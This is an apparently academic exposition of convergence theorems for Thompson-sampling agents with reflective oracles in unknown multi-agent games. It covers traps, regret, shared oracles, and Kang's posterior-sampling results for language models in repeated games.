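If all the agents use Thompson sampling, the proof requires the Thompson-sampling policy $\pi_T$ to be in $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$. This isn't automatic, because $\pi_T$ is defined only after the oracle, the list of all machines that can query it, and a prior over the environments on that list. If $\pi_T$ were not in $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$, each agent's environment, which contains the other agents, could fall outside its prior, as happens with two copies of AIXI.

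Leike and colleagues state that $\pi_T$ is computable with the oracle, and the proof is again in the thesis. Wyeth and colleagues base their proof on the formula for $\pi_T$ that needs no memory of the last draw. At a step where the agent draws an environment, this formula sums the action probabilities of the optimal policies for all environments in the class, weighting each policy by the posterior probability of its environment.

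The program first needs the action probabilities of each optimal policy $\pi^*_\rho$. These policies use the oracle to break ties, so the program must find the probability of each oracle reply, which it can't determine from a single reply. It can do so using a second machine that makes the same query and outputs the reply. This machine always halts, so a binary search for its output probability converges to the right value.

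Bayes' rule computes the posterior weights by dividing by the probability ξ that the mixture gave to the percepts so far. This probability is never zero, because the class includes an environment in which all percepts are equally likely at every step.

The program also has to determine where it can cut off the infinite sum. Suppose the prior gives the $k$-th machine on the list a weight of $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. These weights add up to 1, and the machines after the first $K$ have a combined weight of $\frac{1}{K+1}$. No environment gives the percepts a probability above 1, so leaving out these machines changes the result by at most $\frac{1}{(K+1)\,\xi}$. If the mixture has predicted 20 percepts no better than fair coin tosses, ξ is $2^{-20}$, and a precision of 0.01 requires about 105 million machines. The computation is long but finite, and the program can use this bound to determine when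 to stop.

Between draws, the formula also divides by the probability that $\pi_T$ gave to the agent's actions since the last draw. This probability can't be zero either, because for any finite sequence of actions, the class contains an environment that fits the history and in which that sequence is the only best plan, and the agent had some chance of drawing that environment.

The agent follows a plan until the remaining discount weight has fallen to a fraction $\varepsilon_t$. A program that can only approximate this weight can't always determine whether it has reached $\varepsilon_t$, but Wyeth and colleagues note that an approximate cutoff is enough, because the optimality proof only needs the remaining fraction to tend to 0.

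The policy $\pi_T$ is therefore in the class, so every agent's subjective environment is in $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$ and has positive prior weight. The convergence theorem thus applies to Thompson-sampling agents.

### Why the prior has to add up to 1

The cutoff worked because the program could compute how much weight was left. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the weights to add up to 1 and to be estimable, meaning that a program can compute them to any chosen precision.

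A weaker condition is that the weights are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can compute lower bounds that approach them but may be unable to compute how close the bounds are. If such weights add up to exactly 1, they are also estimable, because once the lower bounds total 0.99, no weight can exceed its bound by more than 0.01.

The Solomonoff prior, AIXI's usual prior, is lower semicomputable, but its weights add up to less than 1. Dividing every weight by the total would make them add up to 1, but a program can only approximate the total from below. Suppose the program has so far found weights of 0.2 for environment A and 0.1 for environment B, which gives A two thirds of the total. If B's weight later rises to 0.4, A's share falls to one third. If A's weight rises to 0.5 instead, its share rises to five sixths, so the program can't bound the share from either side.

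Letting the oracle complete each weight separately doesn't help either, because it could raise weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9 each, for example.

Leike and colleagues list the Solomonoff prior as a possible choice and say in a footnote that its shortfall doesn't matter. This is true for their results about Bayes-optimal agents. But the thesis's proof for Thompson sampling assumes that a program can compute the posterior weights, which this prior doesn't guarantee. Wyeth and colleagues write that Thompson sampling "seems" not to be computable with the oracle under such a prior, but they don't prove this.

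The convergence theorem still holds, because some priors meet the stricter condition, such as $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. They give less weight than the Solomonoff prior to environments with short descriptions. If the list orders machines by length, a program of 1,000 bits comes at about position $2^{1000}$ and gets a weight of about $2^{-2000}$, compared with at least roughly $2^{-1000}$ under the Solomonoff prior. The difference is much larger for a program that is long but regular. A million-bit program with a 1,000-bit description gets a weight of about $2^{-2{,}000{,}000}$ instead of roughly $2^{-1000}$. An agent may take much longer to learn such an environment, but the theorem only requires the weight to be positive.

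### Thompson sampling in matching pennies

Leike applies the theorem to two Thompson-sampling agents in matching pennies. As with agents that know the game, an ε-Nash equilibrium keeps each agent's value within ε of 1/2. If one agent's choices became predictable, the other could exploit them, and at least one agent would have a better response available.

Suppose both agents have a discount factor of 0.5 and their expected gaps at some late step are 0.001 each. The probability that either gap is 0.02 or more is at most 2 × 0.001/0.02, or 10 per cent. Otherwise the agents are in a 0.02-Nash equilibrium, and by the bound $|q-\tfrac12| \leq 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for this game, each shows heads with probability between 42 and 58 per cent.

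These odds are conditional on the rounds played so far, which both agents can work out from their own rewards. Neither can see which environment the other has drawn, so the draw works like a coin toss. The agent then follows its drawn plan for several rounds, and its first moves may reveal the plan. For the odds to stay near even in the later rounds, the plans it is likely to draw must either be hard to tell apart by their first moves or choose moves at random.

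The theorem shows that each agent is likely to play an ε-best response at any given late step, but failures can still recur forever, as in the α path example. Leike's claim that each agent will eventually always play an ε-best response is therefore stronger than the theorem. The theorem does imply that the expected share of steps at which an agent fails tends to 0.

Leike shows that with probability 1 each agent's posterior weight on each environment converges. The limiting posterior may still be split between several environments, in which case the agent keeps sampling all of them.

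### One policy for every computable game

The theorem has a corollary that doesn't mention the oracle. There are limit-computable policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ such that for any computable game, any ε > 0 and any agent $i$, the probability that $\pi_i$ is an ε-best response tends to 1.

This statement fixes the policies before the game, so the same policies work in every computable game with the given sets of actions and percepts. By contrast, the mutually optimal policies for agents who know the game are built for one game at a time. All the agents can even use the same policy, $\pi_T$, with the same prior and discount function. The definition of $\pi_T$ doesn't refer to the number of agents, so the policy works for any number of players.

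The proof of the corollary uses a limit-computable reflective oracle. A program with this oracle can compute $\pi_T$'s action probabilities to any given precision with finitely many queries. An ordinary program can do the same calculation with estimates of the oracle's answers, and keep repeating it with better estimates and higher precision. Since the estimates converge to the oracle's actual answers, the calculated probabilities converge to those of $\pi_T$.

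### What the agents need not know

An agent needs to know the possible actions and percepts and how it discounts future rewards. It also needs a suitable prior and access to the same oracle as the other agents. Because its hypotheses are about whole environments, it can start out ignorant of everything else, including how its own rewards arise, what the other agents want, and how many of them there are, if any.

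Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes much more, and its conclusion is also different:

| | Bayes-optimal agents in known games | Thompson-sampling agents in unknown games |
|---|---|---|
| Game | one round, repeated forever | any game that a program with the oracle can compute |
| Own rewards | known from the start | learned |
| Others' actions | visible | may stay hidden |
| Beliefs | about each opponent separately | about the environment as a whole |
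| Conclusion | play resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | each policy is an ε-best response |
| Certainty | with probability 1, from some step on | with a probability that tends to 1 |

Neither conclusion implies the other. The Bayes-optimal agent that wrongly feared grim trigger fell short of its best response by 0.25 at every step, although its play matched a Nash equilibrium. The Thompson-sampling theorem rules out a permanent gap like this one, because it compares the agent's policy with the best response to what the opponent would actually do. But Kalai and Lehrer's agents eventually stay near equilibrium play permanently, while Thompson-sampling agents may keep departing from it on rare occasions.

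### Judging a policy by what its agent has seen

Each agent's gap in the theorem depends on its own history $h^i_{<t}$, so a best response is the best an agent can do with what it has seen. For example, suppose an opponent hides a coin at every step, with heads up 70 per cent of the time, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for guessing correctly but learns nothing else. Always guessing heads has an expected reward of 0.7 per step and is an exact best response. Someone who could see the coins would get 1 at every step, but the gap does not include this difference.

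The history doesn't contain the agent's next draw either, so a 1 per cent chance of drawing a bad plan adds at most 0.01 to the gap at that step, even if the agent then draws that plan.

### Opponents outside the class

The theorem covers exactly those opponents whose policies are in the reflective class, which includes every policy that an ordinary program can compute. A Thompson-sampling agent can lose forever to an opponent outside the class.

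Suppose agent 1 uses $\pi_T$ in matching pennies and wins when the pennies match. Agent 2 always shows the side that $\pi_T$ is less likely to show after the current history, and it shows heads if both sides are equally likely. Agent 1 then wins each round with probability at most 1/2, so its value is never above 1/2. But agent 2's choice is a fixed function of the history, so some other policy for agent 1 would win every round. The gap between the optimal value and agent 1's value is therefore at least 1/2 at every step. The theorem rules this out when agent 2's policy is in the class, so that policy must lie outside it.

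Agent 2 could still use a reflective oracle, as long as it differs from agent 1's. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over actions can come from some reflective oracle, because an oracle may assign any output distribution to a machine that never halts, though no single oracle produces every distribution.

Suppose that agent 2 changes only what it does at ties. It queries the shared oracle on whether $\pi_T$ shows heads with probability above 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A program can do this with one query, so the new policy is in the class and the theorem applies. Agent 1's value is still at most 1/2. Whenever $\pi_T$ favours one side, agent 1 could win the current round for certain and toss fair coins afterwards, which is worth $1-\gamma/2$. Its gap in such a round is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)/2$, or 0.05 for a discount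 factor of 0.9. By the theorem, the probability of a gap that large tends to 0, so in the long run $\pi_T$ must show heads with probability exactly 1/2 in almost every round. The oracle makes this possible because it sets the probabilities with which the optimal policies inside $\pi_T$ choose between equally good actions.

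## What the convergence guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that each Thompson-sampling agent's probability of playing an ε-best response tends to 1. An agent can meet this standard and still never stop lapsing occasionally, respond badly to a surprise, or permanently ruin its prospects. The theorem also doesn't determine how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents reach, and it assumes that they all use the same oracle.

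### Lapses can recur forever

Suppose an agent falls short of an ε-best response at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently of what happens at other steps. The probability that it plays well at every step from $T+1$ to $2T$ is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{T+1}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{T+2}\Big)\cdots\Big(1-\frac{1}{2T}\Big)=\frac{T}{2T}=\frac12$$

Each time the agent's age doubles, it has a 1/2 chance of lapsing at least once more, whether it is a thousand steps old or a billion. If ten agents lapse independently in this way, the chance that none lapses while their age doubles is 1 in 1,024.

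If the probability of a lapse were $1/t^2$ instead, the chance of any lapse after step $T$ would be $1/(T+1)$, and the lapses would eventually end. The theorem allows both patterns, because both probabilities tend to 0.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling can keep lapsing forever, though less and less often. In the earlier example of the α path, an agent that fails on the path at step 1,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying it again at each later draw. Each draw commits the agent for about 110 steps by then, so the next failure comes roughly 110,000 steps later, and the one after that takes more than a hundred times as long. Kalai and Lehrer's Bayes-optimal agents do better, because with probability 1 their play eventually stays close to equilibrium play for good.

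### Histories that never occur

Agents that know the game and each other's policies can reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Leike and colleagues point out that learning agents generally don't reach one, because they don't learn to predict the results of actions that nobody takes. They may therefore respond badly when someone takes such an action.

This weaker form of equilibrium can leave every agent with less reward. Suppose two agents with a discount factor of 0.9 each receive a reward of 0.8 at every step. Agent 2 can open a door only at step 1,000. If it does, agent 1 must pull one of two levers at the next step. The left lever gives both agents a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the right lever gives both 0. Agent 1 has seen no evidence about which lever is better, so it considers both equally likely to be the good one and pulls each with probability 1/2.

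Opening the door is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 to agent 2, so its best response is to leave the door closed. Agent 1's policy is also a best response, because agent 1 never has to choose a lever. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium, and each gets 0.8. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 1 would pull the left lever, and agent 2 would open the door and get 0.98.

Leike and colleagues consider the weaker form unavoidable for agents that don't know their environment, since an agent can't learn about parts of the environment it never interacts with. Thompson sampling does offer some protection, because it gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability. If a surprising history $h$ has probability $p$ and $X_t$ is an agent's gap at step $t$, then

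$$P(X_t \geq \varepsilon \mid h) \;\leq\; \frac{P(X_t \geq \varepsilon)}{p}$$

The right-hand side tends to 0, so the agents approach equilibrium again even after a surprise, though this may take a very long time. If $p$ is one in a million, the overall probability of a gap must fall below one in 100 million before the bound guarantees a probability below 1 per cent after $h$. The bound also gives no guarantee about an agent's first response to the surprise, which was all that mattered when agent 1 had to choose a lever.

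### Traps

Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1/2 at every step from its routine, and one action it has never tried leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent assigns a posterior probability of 10 per cent to an environment in which this action gives a reward of 1 forever, and its routine provides no evidence for or against that environment. A Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs values the action at 0.1 and never takes it. A Thompson-sampling agent takes it as soon as it draws the wrong environment. The probability that this happens within 22 draws is about 90 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a new draw every 44 steps, 22 draws take fewer than 1,000 steps.

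A different prior can delay the mistake but can't rule it out. For any trap within the agent's reach, the reflective class includes an environment that is identical to the true one except that the trap leads to a reward of 1 forever. The two environments predict the same percepts until the agent enters the trap, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays fixed until then. Since the true environment's weight doesn't tend to 0, neither does the other's. If the trap stays open and the agent's routine gives a reward below 1, the agent eventually enters the trap with probability 1.

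Once the agent is in the trap, every policy is worth 0, so whatever the agent does counts as an exact best response under the theorem. Leike observes that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them all, since any of them might hide a large reward. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

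### Regret and recovery

The gap ignores any loss that the agent can no longer undo. Regret, another standard measure in reinforcement learning, counts these losses by comparing total rewards from the first step:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over all policies, and rewards are not discounted. A policy has sublinear regret if $R_m/m$ tends to 0, meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible average.

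No policy can guarantee this in every environment. In an example Leike takes from Hutter, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent must choose without knowing which is which. If it always chooses the same action, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two possible environments. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected regret is $m/2$ in both. Either way, its gap is zero from the second step on.

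Leike shows that asymptotic optimality in mean does lead to sublinear regret if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. He calls an environment μ recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The formula compares two agents that both play optimally from step $t$ on. Before then, one also played optimally, while the other followed the most damaging policy. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from step $t$ on approaches zero as $t$ grows.

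In a game, recoverability depends on how the other agents respond to mistakes. The table shows an agent's optimal value against three opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Opponent | Agent has always cooperated | Agent has just defected for the first time | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | 0.675 | only if the horizon grows |
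| Grim trigger | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |

Against tit-for-tat, the agent has to accept one round with no reward before cooperation resumes. Under geometric discounting, the agent loses 0.075 of the value in this round at any age, so the difference never vanishes. Leike suggests the discount weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, under which the effective horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age. With these weights, the agent loses less than 0.004 in the same round at step 10,000.

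The regret theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The main step of the proof converts discounted rewards into total rewards. Suppose that from step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted reward is always less than ε below that of any competing policy that started at step 1. The agent's total shortfall after $m$ steps is then at most

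$$t_0 + \varepsilon(m - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon)$$

For $t_0$ = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 44 steps, the total shortfall comes to about 20,000 after a million steps, or 0.02 per step. The average shortfall eventually approaches ε, which can be as small as we like. Recoverability matters because without it the competitor might be in a much better situation at step $t_0$, and the agent could never catch up.

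Without recoverability, even an exact best response can have linear regret, because discounting gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now and get nothing afterwards, or get 0.05 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.1 and the second 0.05, so the best response is to take the reward now. After 1,000 steps, the agent has received a total reward of 1 instead of 50.

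### Convergence to a bad equilibrium

A grim-trigger opponent is a trap in which the punishment comes from another agent. Suppose a Thompson-sampling agent and a grim-trigger player have been cooperating, and each gets 3/4 per step. The Thompson-sampling agent gives 90 per cent of its posterior to the truth and 10 per cent to an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, against which the best plan would be to defect forever. By the same calculation as before, the probability that the agent defects within 22 draws is about 90 per cent. Once it does, the opponent defects forever and the agent's best response is to defect as well, so both get 1/4 per step from then on.

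This outcome satisfies the theorem. Mutual defection is an exact Nash equilibrium, and the Thompson-sampling agent's gap is zero in every round after its first defection. But mutual cooperation is also one for patient enough agents, and it gave both players three times as much reward. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would have kept cooperating, since it values defection at about 0.39 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.325).

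Defecting as an experiment isn't always a mistake. It would increase the agent's reward against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, and the agent can't learn which opponent it faces without defecting.

A forgiving opponent limits the agent's loss because the two can return to cooperation. If the agent tests a tit-for-tat player by committing to defect for 44 steps, it gets 1 once and then 1/4 each time, a total of 11.75 instead of the 33 it would get by cooperating. It loses another 0.75 restoring cooperation, so the whole test loses it 22 units of reward.

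The theorem does imply a lower bound on the agents' rewards. The optimal value is never below what an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do, so an agent that plays an ε-best response gets at least that amount minus ε. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1/4 by always defecting, so mutual defection is the worst outcome two agents can converge to. The bound depends on the agent's current situation, so it is low for an agent that has already entered a trap.

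Above this lower bound, the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. This can depend on their priors, the environments they draw, and the oracle. Two groups of agents with identical priors can end up in different equilibria of the same game because one agent in one group drew an unlikely environment early.

### No rate of convergence

The theorem only describes behavior in the limit, so it doesn't constrain any finite number of steps. A policy that always plays α for the first billion steps and then starts Thompson sampling still satisfies the guarantee. Leike notes that an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" under asymptotic criteria. He would prefer finite guarantees, such as explicit bounds on regret or on the number of bad steps, but writes that these are impossible in a setting this general without further assumptions.

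For example, suppose the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defects until the agent has played a password, one particular sequence of 30 actions, and then cooperates forever whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.99, playing the password and then defecting is worth at least $0.99^{30}$, about 0.74, while defecting forever without it is worth 0.25. An agent that doesn't know the password is therefore far from a best response.

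There are about a billion sequences of 30 actions, and each step can complete at most one new sequence. Any policy therefore needs more than 500 million steps to find the password, on average over the possible passwords. A password of 137 actions would still be worth entering, and finding it would take about $2^{136}$ steps on average. All these opponents are ordinary programs, so they belong to the reflective class.

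The opponent could also ignore the agent's actions until step $T$ and only then start waiting for the password. Since $T$ can be any number, no fixed number of steps guarantees that an agent is close to a best response against every opponent. For the same reason, an agent can't tell from its history that it has converged.

An agent that falls into a trap can lose everything it could have earned, so there is no useful bound on its losses before convergence. In a recoverable environment, Leike's theorem ensures that the average loss tends to 0, but it gives no rate.

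### One oracle for every agent

When a Thompson-sampling agent plays against ordinary programs, it can use any reflective oracle, because every reflective class contains all such programs. The choice of oracle matters when the other agents also use one, because a class built with one oracle may not contain a policy that uses another.

Two agents with different oracles can fail even at a game in which each gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same action. One consistent oracle makes both agents choose action 1, and another makes both choose action 0. If each agent uses a different one of these oracles, their actions differ and both get nothing. Each predicts the other incorrectly because its oracle's answers are for an agent that uses the same oracle. Agents that play repeatedly could learn from such failures, but the theorem guarantees this only if each agent's environment is in the other's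 class.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They find it easier to justify an agent using one oracle to model both itself and its environment, since this requires no agreement with anyone else. They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might share an oracle. A common culture could plausibly lead its members to expect the same equilibrium in familiar games, but the theorem requires much more, because the agents' oracles must agree on every query about every program.

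Real agents would have to replace the oracle with something computable, and different designers might well choose different replacements. Even the algorithm that converges to a reflective oracle can produce different results, because several guesses may pass its test at each depth and it can continue with any of them. Two agents that try the guesses in different orders can therefore converge to different oracles. Agents that use the same order will still sometimes disagree if one has had longer to compute.

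The shared oracle also selects an equilibrium before the agents meet, whereas real agents would have to settle on one themselves. A more realistic theory would have to either explain how agents come to agree, perhaps through negotiation, or identify a natural family of oracles in which anything an agent computes with one oracle can be approximately computed with any other. No one seems to have found such a family.

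### Gentler exploration and stronger equilibria

Thompson sampling has to follow many bad draws before it converges, each for a whole effective horizon. This is especially wasteful when the horizon grows with the agent's age. With discount weights $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$ and ε = 0.01, a draw at step $t$ commits the agent for about $99t$ steps. A bad draw at step 1,000 therefore lasts until about step 100,000, and another bad draw then lasts until about step 10 million, by which time the agent has spent 99 per cent of its steps on the second draw.

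One might hope to replace Thompson sampling with a gentler form of exploration, at least under additional assumptions about the game. One might also hope for a stronger conclusion, such as convergence to subgame-perfect equilibrium or even to proper equilibrium, in which each policy remains a best response when the others make rare mistakes, and mistakes that lose more reward are much rarer than those that lose less.

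Since 2016, researchers have made more progress on exploration by a single agent than on games. In a game with a bounded effective horizon, for example, Inq's stronger guarantee would rule out lapses that recur forever, but only if Inq's policy is in the reflective class, and no one seems to have proved that it is. Eight years after the original convergence theorem, Wyeth and colleagues published a version that still uses Thompson sampling to obtain its learning agents and reaches the same kind of equilibrium.

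Inq would be no safer around traps, because it is asymptotically optimal and so also has to explore them. Mentee is safer because a mentor explores for it. If the mentor never defects against a grim-trigger opponent, Mentee doesn't need to try defecting, and cooperation can survive. But Mentee only has to match its mentor, whose policy may be far from a best response, so agents like Mentee needn't converge to a Nash equilibrium.

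Convergence to stronger equilibria is hard to prove for a different reason, because agents can't learn to respond well in situations that never arise. A proof would have to assume that these situations occur often enough to learn from, for example because every agent occasionally takes each available action by mistake. In games with traps, such mistakes would eventually be fatal, so the proof would also have to exclude those games or assume that mistakes are rare enough for the agents to survive.

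## Posterior sampling by language models in repeated games

Nobody can build an agent with a reflective oracle, but language models already play repeated games. A language model samples its words from a distribution that depends on what it has read, so it may act somewhat like an agent that samples hypotheses. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents that sample hypotheses eventually play like an approximate Nash equilibrium in many known repeated games, and tests the idea on one model.

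The proof needs no oracle because it assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the other agents' actual policies, which Leike and colleagues used the oracle to prove.

### Sampling one opponent and replying to it

Each of Kang's agents has a finite list of policies that its opponents might follow, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It chooses its actions by *posterior-sampling best response*:

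1. Draw one policy from the list according to the posterior.
2. Choose a plan for the rest of the game that is a best response to this policy.

This resembles Thompson sampling, except that the agent knows the game, so its hypotheses are only about its opponents. Kang prefers this rule to exact maximisation because several experiments found that language models don't maximise expected reward, even under the probabilities they report.

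Let $p(g)$ be the posterior probability of policy $g$. By the agent's own beliefs, the policy it draws is the true one with probability $\sum_g p(g)^2$, and its plan is then the best possible. Compared with a Bayes-optimal plan, it therefore expects to lose at most

$$1 - \sum_g p(g)^2$$

With two policies at 90 and 10 per cent, this is 0.18. At 99 and 1 per cent, it is about 0.02.

This bound also counts errors that don't matter. Call two policies equivalent after a history if every plan of the agent has the same value against both. Let β be the posterior weight of the policies that are not equivalent to the opponents' actual policy, and let $M$ be the value of a best response to the actual policy. Under the agent's beliefs, sampling is worth at least $(1-\beta)^2M$, and no plan is worth more than $(1-\beta)M + \beta$. The loss is therefore at most

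$$\beta + \beta(1-\beta)M \leq 2\beta$$

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for this rule has five assumptions:

- The agents play a known stage game forever and see every action.
- Each agent's list contains its opponents' actual policy, with positive prior probability.
- With probability 1, the posterior weight of the policies equivalent to the actual one tends to 1.
- After every history that play reaches, each agent carries out the plan it selected there.
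- The stage game is not an MM\* game, a class that Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, defined and that includes matching pennies.

The second assumption, a grain of truth, brings back the grain of truth problem. An opponent's actual policy is to draw from its own list and reply, and that list must in turn contain the first agent's policy. Kang doesn't construct lists that each contain the other agent's policy.

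The third assumption can fail even when an agent plays perfectly. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger and the agent's list also contains tit-for-tat. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is a best response to both, so the agent cooperates whichever it draws. The opponent therefore never punishes it, and the posterior never changes. But the two policies aren't equivalent, because a single defection would reduce the agent's payoff much more against grim trigger.

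Kang avoids this by keeping such near-duplicates off the list. If every policy on the list is deterministic and each wrong one eventually predicts an action the opponent doesn't take, the opponent's play will rule out the wrong ones and the third assumption holds. However, such a list can't include an opponent whose actions depend on random draws.

An agent that resamples in every round doesn't strictly meet the fourth assumption, because it may abandon each plan after one action. This is probably harmless in the long run. If the weight of the non-equivalent policies stays below β, the agent takes a suboptimal action with probability at most β in each round, which lowers its value by at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. For β = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.01.

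### From sampling to equilibrium play

As β tends to 0, each agent's plan becomes nearly optimal under its beliefs. The grain of truth also makes each agent's forecasts merge with the truth, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The agents therefore reach an approximate subjective equilibrium, and the remaining step is to find a Nash equilibrium with nearly the same play.

Kang measures the distance between two distributions of play, $P$ and $Q$, by

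$$d(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \sup_{E}\,|P(E) - Q(E)|$$

where the supremum in the $k$-th term covers events that the first $k$ rounds decide. This measure gives little weight to the distant future. The terms after the tenth add at most 0.001 in total.

The last step adapts a proof by Norman. It begins by cutting the game off after $T$ rounds, with $T$ so large that later rewards hardly matter. If the agents' forecasts were exactly right, Kalai and Lehrer's replacement argument would give a Nash equilibrium with the same play.

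The proof for nearly correct forecasts is by contradiction. Suppose a sequence of policies had forecasting errors shrinking to zero, but their play stayed at least some fixed distance from the play of every approximate equilibrium. Since a game of $T$ rounds has finitely many histories, some subsequence of these policies would converge to a limit in which the forecasts are exact. The replacement argument gives an equilibrium with the same play as the limit, so play along the subsequence would eventually come close to the play of that equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

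The conclusion is that for every ε > 0, with probability 1, from some time on the agents' future play is within ε of that of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Norman's version requires the agents to play nearly optimally under their beliefs from the start, while Kang's requires this only from some step on, which allows for bad draws early on.

For agents that sample in this way, the assumptions support the stronger conclusion that the agents' plans themselves form an ε-Nash equilibrium as β tends to 0. With probability $1-\beta$, an agent draws a policy equivalent to the actual one, and its plan is then an exact best response to what its opponents do. On average, the plan therefore falls at most β short of a best response. The third assumption rules out a lasting false fear of punishment, like that of the agent who wrongly expected grim trigger.

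### Why the theorem leaves out matching pennies

The version of Nachbar's impossibility theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) requires agents to learn any play that a diverse class of policies could produce. This includes play against what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", an opponent whose behaviour makes the agent's own policy a bad reply. Norman points out that in a coordination game, an evil twin also hurts itself. If both agents get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, an opponent that always chooses a different action from the agent also gets 0. Two agents that optimise and predict each other would never play like this, so they don't need to be able to learn it.

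Norman proves that agents reach approximate Nash equilibrium if they can learn the play that optimising agents actually produce. In coordination games, for example, agents with a uniform prior over all policies with a long enough, bounded memory can meet this condition. In matching pennies, however, the evil twin, which Norman calls an "evil genius", wins every round, so it is optimising too.

Two numbers for each agent identify the games with this problem. The first, $\varphi_i$, is the lowest expected reward to which the others can hold agent $i$ in one round when it replies as well as it can. The second is

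$$\Phi_i^* = \max_{a_i}\;\min_{a_{-i}\in BR(a_i)} u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $BR(a_i)$ contains the opponents' best responses to action $a_i$. This is the most agent $i$ can get from a single action if its opponents know that action and reply in their own interest, breaking ties against it. A game is an MM\* game if $\Phi_i^* < \varphi_i$ for every agent.

In matching pennies, whichever side agent 1 shows, agent 2's best response is to show the other. Agent 1 gets 0 either way, so $\Phi_1^* = 0$. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin but can't push it any lower, so $\varphi_1 = 1/2$. The same holds for agent 2, whose every action agent 1 would match:

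| Game | $\Phi_i^*$ for each agent | $\varphi_i$ for each agent | MM\* game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1/2 | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier rewards | 1/4 | 1/4 | no |
| Coordination game above | 1 | 1/2 | no |

Kang's theorem therefore excludes matching pennies. But Norman proves that learning is impossible in MM\* games only for agents with low enough discount factors, and only when the class of policies is diverse in Nachbar's sense and satisfies purity. In his proof, an agent with a deterministic policy learns to expect about $\Phi_i^*$, while an optimising agent always expects at least about $\varphi_i$.

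Kang excludes MM\* games at every discount factor, although the convergence proof never uses the exclusion. Suppose that in matching pennies, one of the excluded games, each agent's list contains only the policy of tossing a fair coin, and each agent replies to that policy by tossing a fair coin. Then all the other assumptions hold, and the agents are in equilibrium from the first round. With a broader list, the other assumptions are hard to meet in the excluded games.

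The reflective class can include matching pennies because it lacks purity, so neither Nachbar's nor Norman's impossibility result applies to it. Its agents can randomise between tied actions, with probabilities that the oracle sets.

### Payoffs that the agents have to learn

Kang extends the theorem to agents that don't know their payoffs. Each agent still sees every action but only its own reward, with random noise added. It has a second finite list that contains possible tables of its own average rewards, and it draws a table as well as an opponent policy before choosing its plan.

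The extension also requires that the agent know how the noise is distributed, that its list contain the true table with positive prior probability, and that the posterior weight of the tables equivalent to the true one tend to 1. Two tables are equivalent if they give every plan the same value against each opponent policy the agent considers. If the remaining tables have posterior weight δ, the agent's plan is within $2\beta + 4\delta$ of optimal under its true average rewards and its beliefs about its opponents. The agents must also base their plans only on past actions and use their private rewards only to update beliefs.

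If the noise is Gaussian with known standard deviation $s$, the weight of every wrong table tends to 0, provided it is wrong about some combination of actions that the agents keep playing in a positive fraction of rounds. Each time they play that combination, an error of size $\Delta$ lowers the logarithm of the wrong table's odds by $\Delta^2/2s^2$ on average. For an error of half a standard deviation, the average drop is 1/8 per round, so after 50 such rounds the odds against the table have typically grown by a factor of about 500.

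Some wrong tables are never tested this way. If two agents settle on mutual cooperation, neither learns more about what it would get by defecting against a cooperator, so a table that is wrong only about this reward keeps its weight. Like the false beliefs in earlier examples, this error can last if it makes defection look worse than it is. The error can be harmless when cooperation is the best plan anyway, but it still violates the third condition.

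### Tests with one language model

Kang tested three decision rules with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model:

- **Direct choice.** The model picks its next action with its default reasoning switched off.
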